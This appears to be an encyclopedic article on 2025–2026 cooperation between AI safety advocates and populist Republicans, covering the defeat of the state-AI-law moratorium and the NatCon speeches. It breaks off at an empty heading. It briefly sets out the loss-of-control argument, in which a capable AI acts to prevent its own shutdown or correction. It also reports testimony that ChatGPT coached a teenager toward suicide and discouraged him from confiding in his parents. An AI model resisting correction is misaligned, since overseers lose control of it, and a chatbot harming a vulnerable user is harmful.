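# Alliances between AI safety advocates and populist conservatives in the United States, 2025–2026

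## AI safety advocates and the populist right before the alliance

In 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates and the populist right, two American groups with little shared history, campaigned together for stricter rules on AI. AI safety advocates are people and organisations who mainly fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or escape human control, and who seek rules to prevent it. The populist right is the part of the Republican coalition that distrusts large corporations and elites as well as government. Its main figures in the AI dispute are Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* programme; Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri; and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser whose group Women for America First held the permit for the Washington rally of January 6, 2021. Both groups opposed the tech right, the technology investors, executives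 and officials allied with President Trump who favour light regulation of AI. The best-known members of the tech right are David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made his AI and crypto adviser, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The partners were an odd match. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes the typical safety advocate as friendly to technology in general and fond of a ride in a driverless taxi, while the MAGA base distrusted the big technology companies from the start. (Justen works at a journalism centre that the largest safety donor funds.)

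### The fear of losing control

Engineers train a large AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers score well on a vast set of examples, and nobody can reliably read from those numbers how the model will behave in situations the training did not cover. Safety advocates worry about what this means for superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which several companies are trying to build. If training left such a system with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, a shutdown or correction would keep it from reaching that goal. Advocates argue that a capable enough system would therefore act to prevent both, and that people, who plan less well, might fail to stop it. They call this loss of control. They also worry about misuse, such as a model helping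 a few people make a biological weapon.

Experts have disagreed throughout about how likely any of this is and how soon it might happen. The Center for AI Policy, a safety lobby group, wrote in 2023 that runaway progress could bring catastrophic risks within three to ten years. That year, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern "speculative science fiction" and asked what evidence supported it.

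Justen traces the AI safety movement to a 1990s mailing list of technological optimists, where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky called for reaching superintelligence as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to make such a system benevolent. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he later argued for shutting down AI development. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, started with evidence-based giving to the very poor and then took up the interests of future generations. By 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to human survival in the coming century.

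The release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022 gave AI safety advocates a public audience. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed the statement.

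### The organisations and their donors

One donor, Open Philanthropy, has funded much of the AI safety field. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and had given more than $530 million to the cause, by Justen's count. Its grantees included the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million in late 2022. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and claimed in its announcement to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

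The Future of Life Institute has enough money to pay for a campaign without other funders. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme soon after its founding in 2014. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. According to the institute's *Finances*, Buterin has no role in its decisions, and it refuses money from Big Tech and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

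Newer groups did most of the lobbying in Washington. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023. It works on both current and catastrophic harms and accepts no money from for-profit corporations. Its page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network among its supporters, and Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years. The AI Policy Network, founded by Daniel Colson, has a narrower aim. Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, an appeal that raised $100,000, says that much of the group's work concerns the risk of humanity losing control of AI systems. Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, runs the group's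 dealings with Congress and the executive branch.

These groups disagreed with one another, above all about Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021 after leaving, reportedly over safety. Yudkowsky's circle saw it as another company building dangerous AI while warning about the danger. People around Open Philanthropy saw it as a cautious company that might set standards for the rest, and they had ties to it. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board until 2024, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. Populists who think billionaires and AI companies run Washington together could cite these ties as evidence.

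### The populist right's quarrel with technology companies

Populist conservatives had been fighting Silicon Valley for years, at first over online speech, before they took much interest in AI. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Conservatives came to believe that the companies were removing right-wing opinion while enjoying this protection. Hawley introduced a bill in 2019 that would have removed the protection from the largest platforms unless they could show that their moderation was politically neutral. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts, Apple and Google dropped the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting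 it. Conservatives called this deplatforming, and it persuaded many of them that a few private companies could silence a president. Hawley published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* a few months later.

The second grievance, which Democrats shared, was social media's effect on children. In February 2023 Hawley proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. At a Senate hearing in January 2024 he pressed Mark Zuckerberg to apologise to parents in the room who blamed social media for harm to their children, and Zuckerberg stood up and did so.

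Populists and technology executives in Trump's coalition disagreed over immigration, particularly the H-1B visa, which lets employers bring in skilled foreign workers and which software firms rely on heavily. In December 2024, Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an investor who had called for looser limits on skilled immigration, as a White House adviser on AI, and activists attacked the appointment. Musk defended the visas, Bannon called them a scam that undercut American workers, and Trump took Musk's side. Although the dispute was about immigration rather than superintelligence, it showed a month before the inauguration that Bannon would publicly attack Trump's technology allies.

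### The tech right's case

The tech right grew partly out of effective accelerationism, an online movement from 2022 whose followers wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Its more sober argument is that faster AI would bring cures and higher productivity sooner, so delay also harms people, even if they can't be identified. Rules also tend to favour companies that can afford lawyers. A start-up or a group that gives its model away free may be unable to meet a requirement that OpenAI could easily meet, so large firms may welcome regulation because it limits competition.

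Competition with China is another argument for developing AI quickly. On this view, if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will not, and the country that sells its chips and models to the rest of the world will set the terms on which others use them. Industry lobbyists made this argument early. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch taking part, and found that it had already softened some lawmakers' language about AI's dangers. As Justen points out, safety advocates also invoke the rivalry with China when they call for a ban on selling it advanced chips, which the tech right resisted.

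The complaint about fifty sets of state rules is harder to answer, because a developer releases one model for the whole country. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. California's legislature passed a bill that year on catastrophic risk from the largest models, co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If many states had passed such laws, a developer would have had to comply with all of them or follow the strictest everywhere, in which case California would in effect have set national policy. This is a good argument for a single federal standard, whether strict or lenient, but Congress had not passed one.

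### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework of 2023

In 2023 Hawley was the senior Republican on a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. After hearings whose witnesses included Altman and Amodei, the two senators announced a framework for AI legislation on September 8, an outline of about a page with no bill text.

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as archived by AGORA, centred on licensing. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with a new independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, might share enforcement with state attorneys general, and would track AI's effects on employment. The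 framework would also let injured people sue AI companies, declare that Section 230 does not cover AI, restrict exports of models and chips to China and Russia, require disclosure about training data and safety, and put "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

That list reflected the concerns of both later partners. The Section 230 clause, the right to sue and the limits for children continued Hawley's campaign against social media. Blumenthal drew the same link when he opened the September 12 hearing, warning that AI would be harder to contain than social media once "this horse" was out of the barn (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The licence and the testing requirement addressed AI safety advocates' fear of catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*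 (2023) "wholeheartedly" supported five elements: licences, safety practices, monitoring by the oversight body, liability and controls on proliferation. It did not include the section on consumers and children. The Center also wanted additions that Hawley had not proposed, such as strict liability (no need to prove negligence) for a developer whose model caused more than $100 million in damage.

In WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), Anna Lenhart, a former head of an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but doubted that one agency could have enough expertise for everything from self-driving cars to housing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said in June that licensing looked like "picking winners".

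The most damaging criticism concerned money. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* showed that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One came straight from OpenAI to work for Blumenthal, whose spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Politico also obtained an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND think tank, sent a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott asked them to keep it off the public internet and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND received more than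 $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies because few could meet the requirements. Politico traced financial and personal links between two of those leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden exactly those two companies and spare smaller ones, and that the organisation had played no part in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon said that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, though a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophe. Politico established access and a shared preference for licences, but not that donors wrote the framework. Altman, whose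 company stood to gain or lose far more, had asked the same subcommittee for licensing in May. The charge that a few rich people were steering AI policy through intermediaries returned in 2026, in the dispute over the funding of the populist group Humans First.

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Congress never enacted the framework.

### Washington in early 2025

Safety advocates had done better with the executive branch. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No company had clearly crossed that threshold at the time. His administration also set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test frontier models, the most capable available. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on January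 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

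Sacks and his allies now made AI policy, and they attacked safety advocates by name. Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, argues that the reason was mostly political. Sacks could not mock worries about jobs or children without offending powerful Republicans, but safety advocates were a safe target because there were "no effective altruists in the GOP". Moskovitz's record as a major Democratic donor made them an even safer one. The Washington Examiner later held that record against groups with ties to him in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

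That left Congress and the states. Republicans held both chambers from January 2025, so the advocates needed Republican votes to pass or block anything that a simple majority could decide, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House proposed in May. Their earlier Republican contacts were not populists. In 2023 Horizon fellows worked for Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and Mitt Romney, the senator most visibly shaken by testimony on AI risk, had since retired. The populists had a large audience and already opposed the same companies.

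Safety advocates could have chosen other partners. Leicht argued later in 2025 that they should strike a bargain with the tech right, whose members at least understood the technology, because populists who gained power through public anxiety about AI might govern it badly. Several groups worked with the populists instead, including the Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed the ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. According to the *Alliance for Secure AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the group's founder and chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the movement in which Kremer had also made her name.

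## May to July 2025: the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI laws

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, came up with the idea for the ban in 2024, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated it at a hearing the next spring. The House Energy and Commerce Committee then put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that Trump wanted to sign by July 4. The clause would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters said this would give Congress time to write a single set of national rules, though the clause did not require Congress to write any. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the measure was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White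 House technology adviser, also backed it.

The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, and few members had paid attention to the AI clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and one of Trump's most vocal supporters, voted for the bill without knowing it contained the clause. She admitted this on June 3 and wrote that she would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. She threatened to oppose it when it came back from the Senate. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes her as saying she would not vote "for the development of Skynet", the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In the same remarks she raised concerns about states' rights and the seizure of private land.

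### The Republican objections

State politicians had the most direct reason to object, since the clause would have frozen laws they had just passed. In early June, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google for five years and spoke against the clause, told Pluribus News that ten years is "a lifetime in technology" (*GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*).

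Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, heard about the clause only after her legislature had finished its session, and it would not meet again for two years. She had helped pass a law protecting children from AI products, and she published an open letter asking the U.S. Senate to drop the clause. Her interview in Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, shows that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state, with guardrails for children, rather than to control the industry strictly.

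On June 27 seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, wrote to the leaders of both chambers. They praised the bill and Trump's aim of American AI dominance, but asked the leaders to remove the ban, which they called a "small portion" of the bill. They cited an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law that makes companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They warned that AI would alter jobs and ways of life but did not mention superintelligence or loss of control. Bill Lee of Tennessee signed, which mattered because his state's senior senator, Marsha Blackburn, was already the best-known Republican critic of the ban.

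Hawley said in early June that the clause had "better be out". On June 24 he promised on Bannon's podcast to remove it, and two people told The Texas Tribune (2025) that he had signed a letter against it with other Republican senators. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported that Bannon was describing AI that month as the most radical transformation in human history, led by "the most irresponsible people". Safety advocates talk in similar terms, but Bannon had many other fights over the budget bill and did not make the clause his priority until the last day.

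### Why a few Republican senators could decide

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Trump's package went through budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures. But under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes.

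A plain ban on state laws involves no federal spending, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband grants, which states would lose if they enforced AI regulations. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on Senate rules, cleared this version, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported on June 26. By the end the condition covered only a new $500 million fund, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House* (2025). A state could therefore keep its AI laws by refusing the money, which would have been easier for California than for a poor rural state.

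Once the parliamentarian had cleared the clause, it would stay in the bill unless a majority voted to remove it. Opponents could force that vote during the "vote-a-rama", the marathon at the end of reconciliation in which senators vote on one amendment after another. Most of the 47 Democrats and allied independents wanted the clause gone. If all 47 voted to remove it, they would need four Republicans to join them, because a tied amendment fails. An amendment to strike a school-voucher programme failed 50–50 that same night, with three Republicans joining the Democrats.

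This route also made dissent easier, because a Republican senator could vote to strike one section and still support the bill, as the governors had said they did. Voting against the whole package would have meant defying Trump on taxes, the border and much else.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Blackburn opposed the clause mainly because of Tennessee's own AI laws and her long campaign for federal rules on children's safety online, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). In 2024 Tennessee had passed a law protecting singers' voices from AI imitation. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a version that seemed to address both concerns. She accepted it partly because she thought Cruz would then help her Kids Online Safety Act through his committee, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

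In the full text printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the pause would last five years instead of ten, and a state that took any of the $500 million could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI during that time. The pause also covered "automated decision systems", which included any software built on machine learning or statistics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Software for hiring or lending would have qualified. The federal government could take back grant funds from a state that took the money and broke the terms, and the wording did not limit this to the new money.

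The exemptions covered "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But such a law was exempt only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could have argued that Tennessee's voice law put such a burden on AI systems. If the company had won, Tennessee would have had to stop enforcing the law or risk its grants.

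A law that applied only to AI developers, such as the California catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom had vetoed, had even less protection because it was not generally applicable. So the deal offered parents and musicians some protection, though it was unreliable, but offered nothing to people who wanted states to regulate frontier models.

LawAI, a legal research group that works on AI risk, published an analysis on Sunday night arguing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. The Consumer Federation of America criticized the same "disproportionate burden" wording in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the result "Section 230 on steroids" (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise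 falls through*).

### Monday, June 30

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's July 2025 report for The Verge, gives the most detailed account of the last day. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump who runs the Article III Project, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, since a clause that satisfied Blackburn would presumably satisfy his audience. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original. They spent much of the day on air attacking "AI amnesty" and urging listeners to call their senators. Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts, a figure nobody else has confirmed.

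Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and offered her his audience's support if she left the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced that she had left. She confirmed it two hours later, and an hour after that she filed an amendment to remove the clause, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Blackburn's spokesperson later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

Trump had approved the compromise at the weekend, and its supporters hoped he would say so in public, which might have brought loyal senators into line. Davis also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite what Davis described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz, according to an Associated Press story carried in Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. A presidential statement was rumoured in Washington for one in the morning, but none came.

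By then, Nguyen estimates, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had brought the Senate to 50–50, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave the ban's opponents a majority. Cruz withdrew the compromise on the Senate floor and blamed outside interests for its failure, including communist China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". The Associated Press noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, published by PBS, that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators. Blackburn answered that the Senate had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology while the states had protected children and performers. Neither senator mentioned the dangers of advanced AI itself.

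The Senate then adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1 on roll call 363, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. The vote took place on the morning of Tuesday, July 1, the date given in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), and shortly after four o'clock according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Congressional Record prints it under Monday, June 30, because the sitting had run through the night. Trump signed the package on July 4 without the clause or the $500 million.

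### What the safety groups did

Safety groups had worked on the clause for weeks. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, credits the youth-led group Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with building a coalition and campaigning, and says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. The Alliance for Secure AI ran advertisements aimed at both left and right. But safety groups were a small part of the opposition. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that it included more than 100 consumer and children's advocacy groups, as well as labour unions, faith organisations, conservative commentators, and attorneys general from both parties. Cantwell's staff collected statements against the compromise in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, including one from a United Church of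 Christ ministry and one from the Writers Guild of America East.

Hawley and Bannon plainly cooperated, since Hawley used Bannon's programme to announce what he would do, but the evidence suggests that the safety groups and Bannon's side acted in parallel rather than together. Transformer says that advocates were circulating LawAI's analysis "at the same time" as Bannon and Davis reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. Transformer, Nguyen and Woolf describe no joint meeting or agreed division of work. Davis's complaint on Monday morning, that the deal was worse than the original, matched what consumer groups were saying, so somebody may have sent him the legal argument, but none of the three reports that anyone did.

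The day after the vote, Jason Van Beek, who runs government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Davis and Bannon described them on *War Room*, and sent her a link to the episode. He credited the two men, whose campaign he had apparently followed as a listener. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised Hawley for being among the first lawmakers to demand the clause's removal.

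The claims for credit all come from interested parties. Republican staff and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely the work of Bannon and Davis, who supplied much of her story. Blackburn's office had good reason to deny that a podcaster had changed a senator's mind. The legal analysis fits Blackburn's public explanation that the wording failed the people it was supposed to protect. The flood of calls better explains why Republicans with no particular interest in Tennessee's laws stopped defending the deal. Blackburn probably needed both, but nobody can test whether one would have been enough.

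### What 99 to 1 measured

On the floor, Cruz said that his agreement with Blackburn would have "passed easily" a few hours earlier. He had a motive to say so, but Nguyen also reported that the votes were in place that morning. The Senate went from being ready to accept a five-year ban to opposing it almost unanimously by the next dawn, and not because its members had reconsidered AI.

Few Republicans had resisted beforehand. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, counts four openly opposed senators at one stage of the fight. Woolf names Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels. Blackburn, Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who was added as a co-sponsor during the same sitting according to the Congressional Record, bring the total to six. Fifty-two Republicans voted for the amendment, so about 46 of them had not publicly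 opposed the ban beforehand, although a few may have objected in private.

Once the ban was certain to be removed, its supporters had good reasons to vote for removal. Voting to keep it would not have saved it, and an opponent could have presented that vote in the next campaign as a vote for Big Tech against children. Cruz told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and proposed a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call and got one. According to Mowshowitz, Neil Chilson, a technology lawyer who supported the ban, said afterwards that the vote was a way to save face, not a real vote. Tillis had announced two days earlier that he would not run again and had said he was now free to vote as he saw fit.

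Nguyen reads the 52 Republican votes as a show of MAGA power, which is partly right, because the populists made it dangerous to be on the losing side. But the best measure of conviction is the four to six Republicans whose defection made the result certain.

### What each side learned

Bannon called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution. He added that he opposed only unregulated AI in the hands of a few executives, not AI itself. For the populists, the lesson was that they could beat the industry and the president's own technology advisers if Trump kept quiet, though their evidence is a single night. Leicht argues that the tech right chose not to fight hard for the clause once the public had noticed it and defeat looked likely. Because it gave up early, he says, its opponents' anger faded before anyone looked for someone to blame.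 Davis's account of pressure from Sacks and Lutnick suggests that they did try to save the clause in private, but it doesn't contradict Leicht about the public fight.

Safety advocates saw that the industry could lose in a Republican Senate. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf he could not remember a recent defeat like it. Transformer had complained on the Monday that the safety movement lost every major fight. Its editor welcomed the vote but thought it a win for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and bet that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks, such as the vetoed Californian bill, would have passed. Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence for that view. She agreed to the pause when she believed it would not harm children and artists, even though it did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk.

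Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had supported the ban, worried that a populist movement now threatened the tech right's plans to out-build China. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee, said that same week that he would look for another way to override state laws. By November, Republicans were fighting over preemption again.

The partners had found that people can stop a bill together while agreeing on very little else. Blackburn's amendment had one operative sentence: "Strike section 40012." Greene could support it for states' rights, Paxton for children, the Writers Guild for its members' work and the Future of Life Institute out of fear of uncontrollable AI, and nobody had to settle whose reason was right. As Mowshowitz points out, an opponent of a bad bill can use every argument against it, including ones he cares little about. The compromise,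 by contrast, had to define AI, list exemptions and say how much burden was too much, and it failed over the wording on burden.

A positive rule would raise all of those questions, and Congress would also have to decide which models it covered, what developers must do before release and which agency would check. The rule would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress would have to settle whether the rule replaced state laws, and the allies of July already disagreed about that. Greene objected in principle to Washington restricting the states, but Blackburn did not. In a statement to MeriTalk for *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. Congress could meet both conditions without writing any rules for frontier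 models.

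## September 2025: why populist conservatives turned against the AI industry

Two months after the Senate vote, leading populists detailed their objections to the AI industry at the fifth National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, held in Washington from September 2 to 4, 2025. The Israeli political theorist Yoram Hazony organises these conferences, which have drawn the nationalist right since 2019, and Vance rose partly through his speeches there. About 1,200 people registered in 2025, including administration staff. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) notes that earlier conferences had discussed technology in terms of censorship, corporate power and culture. This time nearly half the panels dealt explicitly with technology, Nguyen estimates in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, and AI worried the speakers most.

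### The speeches and their reception

The prepared text of Hawley's speech on the morning of September 4 opens with Gilgamesh, the legendary Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that would make him young for ever and loses it to a snake. Hawley likened him to Silicon Valley's technology executives and accused them of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome bodily limits such as ageing and death. He took his main evidence from Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley stressed the words "a few of us" and said that transhumanists look down on farmers, builders and assembly-line workers, while the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he said, a line his office reproduced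 in *ICYMI* (2025).

Hawley made four proposals in his speech. Americans should have a right to meaningful work, with most jobs reserved for people. They should own their data and be able to sue companies that take it, and Congress should repeal Section 230. Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, the government should inspect frontier systems, and strict technical standards should protect children. Congress should also leave the states free to act first. Hawley used the word superintelligence once, in a list of things the companies are racing to build. He described a danger from the people who own AI systems and never suggested that a system might escape its makers' control.

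That evening Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives at the White House, where Zuckerberg sat next to him and Altman thanked him for being "pro-business." *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion piece in the Christian magazine WORLD, is about the contrast between the two events.

Bannon closed the conference. He granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but compared its dangers to a bottomless pit that nobody understood. The crowd applauded when he said he did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, "making decisions for the American people". According to the Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference*, he also urged Trump to cut off Iranian oil sales to China, expel Chinese nationals and hold firm on tariffs. On AI, he told Trump to refuse the industry the "amnesty" that he and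 Davis had fought in June, an amnesty he likened to Section 230.

Few speakers were optimistic about AI. One was Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, where he advised on AI. Another was Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, who argued that the founders of technology companies were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". Nguyen came away thinking that almost nobody agreed with Sankar. The critics ranged from people who thought AI could do some good under the right rules to Miller, who called a race to superintelligence "civilizational suicide".

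Miller's speech shows how one safety advocate adapted the argument about AI's dangers for conservatives. It is weak evidence that conservatives had come to fear loss of control on their own, because Miller had been discussing those dangers within the safety movement for about ten years. He said that superintelligence would ruin five things that national conservatives care about: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He covered extinction first but briefly, because he had found that many listeners thought it too speculative or distant. He spent the rest of the speech on what would go wrong if humanity survived.

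He also wanted a treaty banning the development of superintelligence worldwide, and argued that China could agree because neither country would gain from a machine it could not control. At the same conference, Bannon called for a "hard decouple" from China starting the next morning. A movement that wants to expel Chinese students is an awkward source of support for a treaty with China, although the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while trading very little.

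### Harm to children

The argument about children relies partly on two premises that few people dispute, that a chatbot can seriously harm a child and that the law already restricts what companies may sell to minors. Hawley compared chatbots with driving and drinking, and added the more contentious premise that the companies knew about the danger and accepted it. He cited internal Meta documents that he said permitted "sensual" conversations with children, and the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

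On September 16 Adam's father testified before the Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. In his written statement, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) said ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam "towards suicide". He also accused OpenAI of putting speed and market share ahead of young people's safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports his account that the chatbot discouraged Adam from turning to his parents and offered to write his suicide note. It also reports the testimony of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell died at 14. Both parents were suing AI companies, so they had a legal interest in the claims they made. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) names five witnesses, three parents and two experts, none of them from an AI company.

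Raine, who wanted more than a safer product, said in his written answers to senators (*Questions for the Record*, 2025) that no company should be able to use fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children. He cited a Washington Post columnist who had got past ChatGPT's new parental controls within minutes.

The tech right conceded much of this. Ball told Nguyen that people could reasonably discuss how to make chatbots safer for children, but that the discussion would be fruitless if the other side's real purpose was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". The language at the conference gave him some reason for suspicion. But Hawley had been pressing social media companies over children since before ChatGPT was well known, and the restrictions he proposed for chatbots were narrow enough to debate on their merits.

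Safety advocates and the parents share the premise that companies release models before they know how those models will behave. The argument about loss of control also depends on a second premise, that existing methods would fail on a much more capable system, however careful the company. If OpenAI was merely careless, a more careful company could have prevented Adam's death with those methods, so a parent could accept everything Raine said without accepting the second premise. The two arguments are compatible, and safety groups used both. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the movement's concerns fell into "two big buckets", acute harms and long-term or existential risks, and she discussed the Raines' lawsuit under the first.

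### Loss of work

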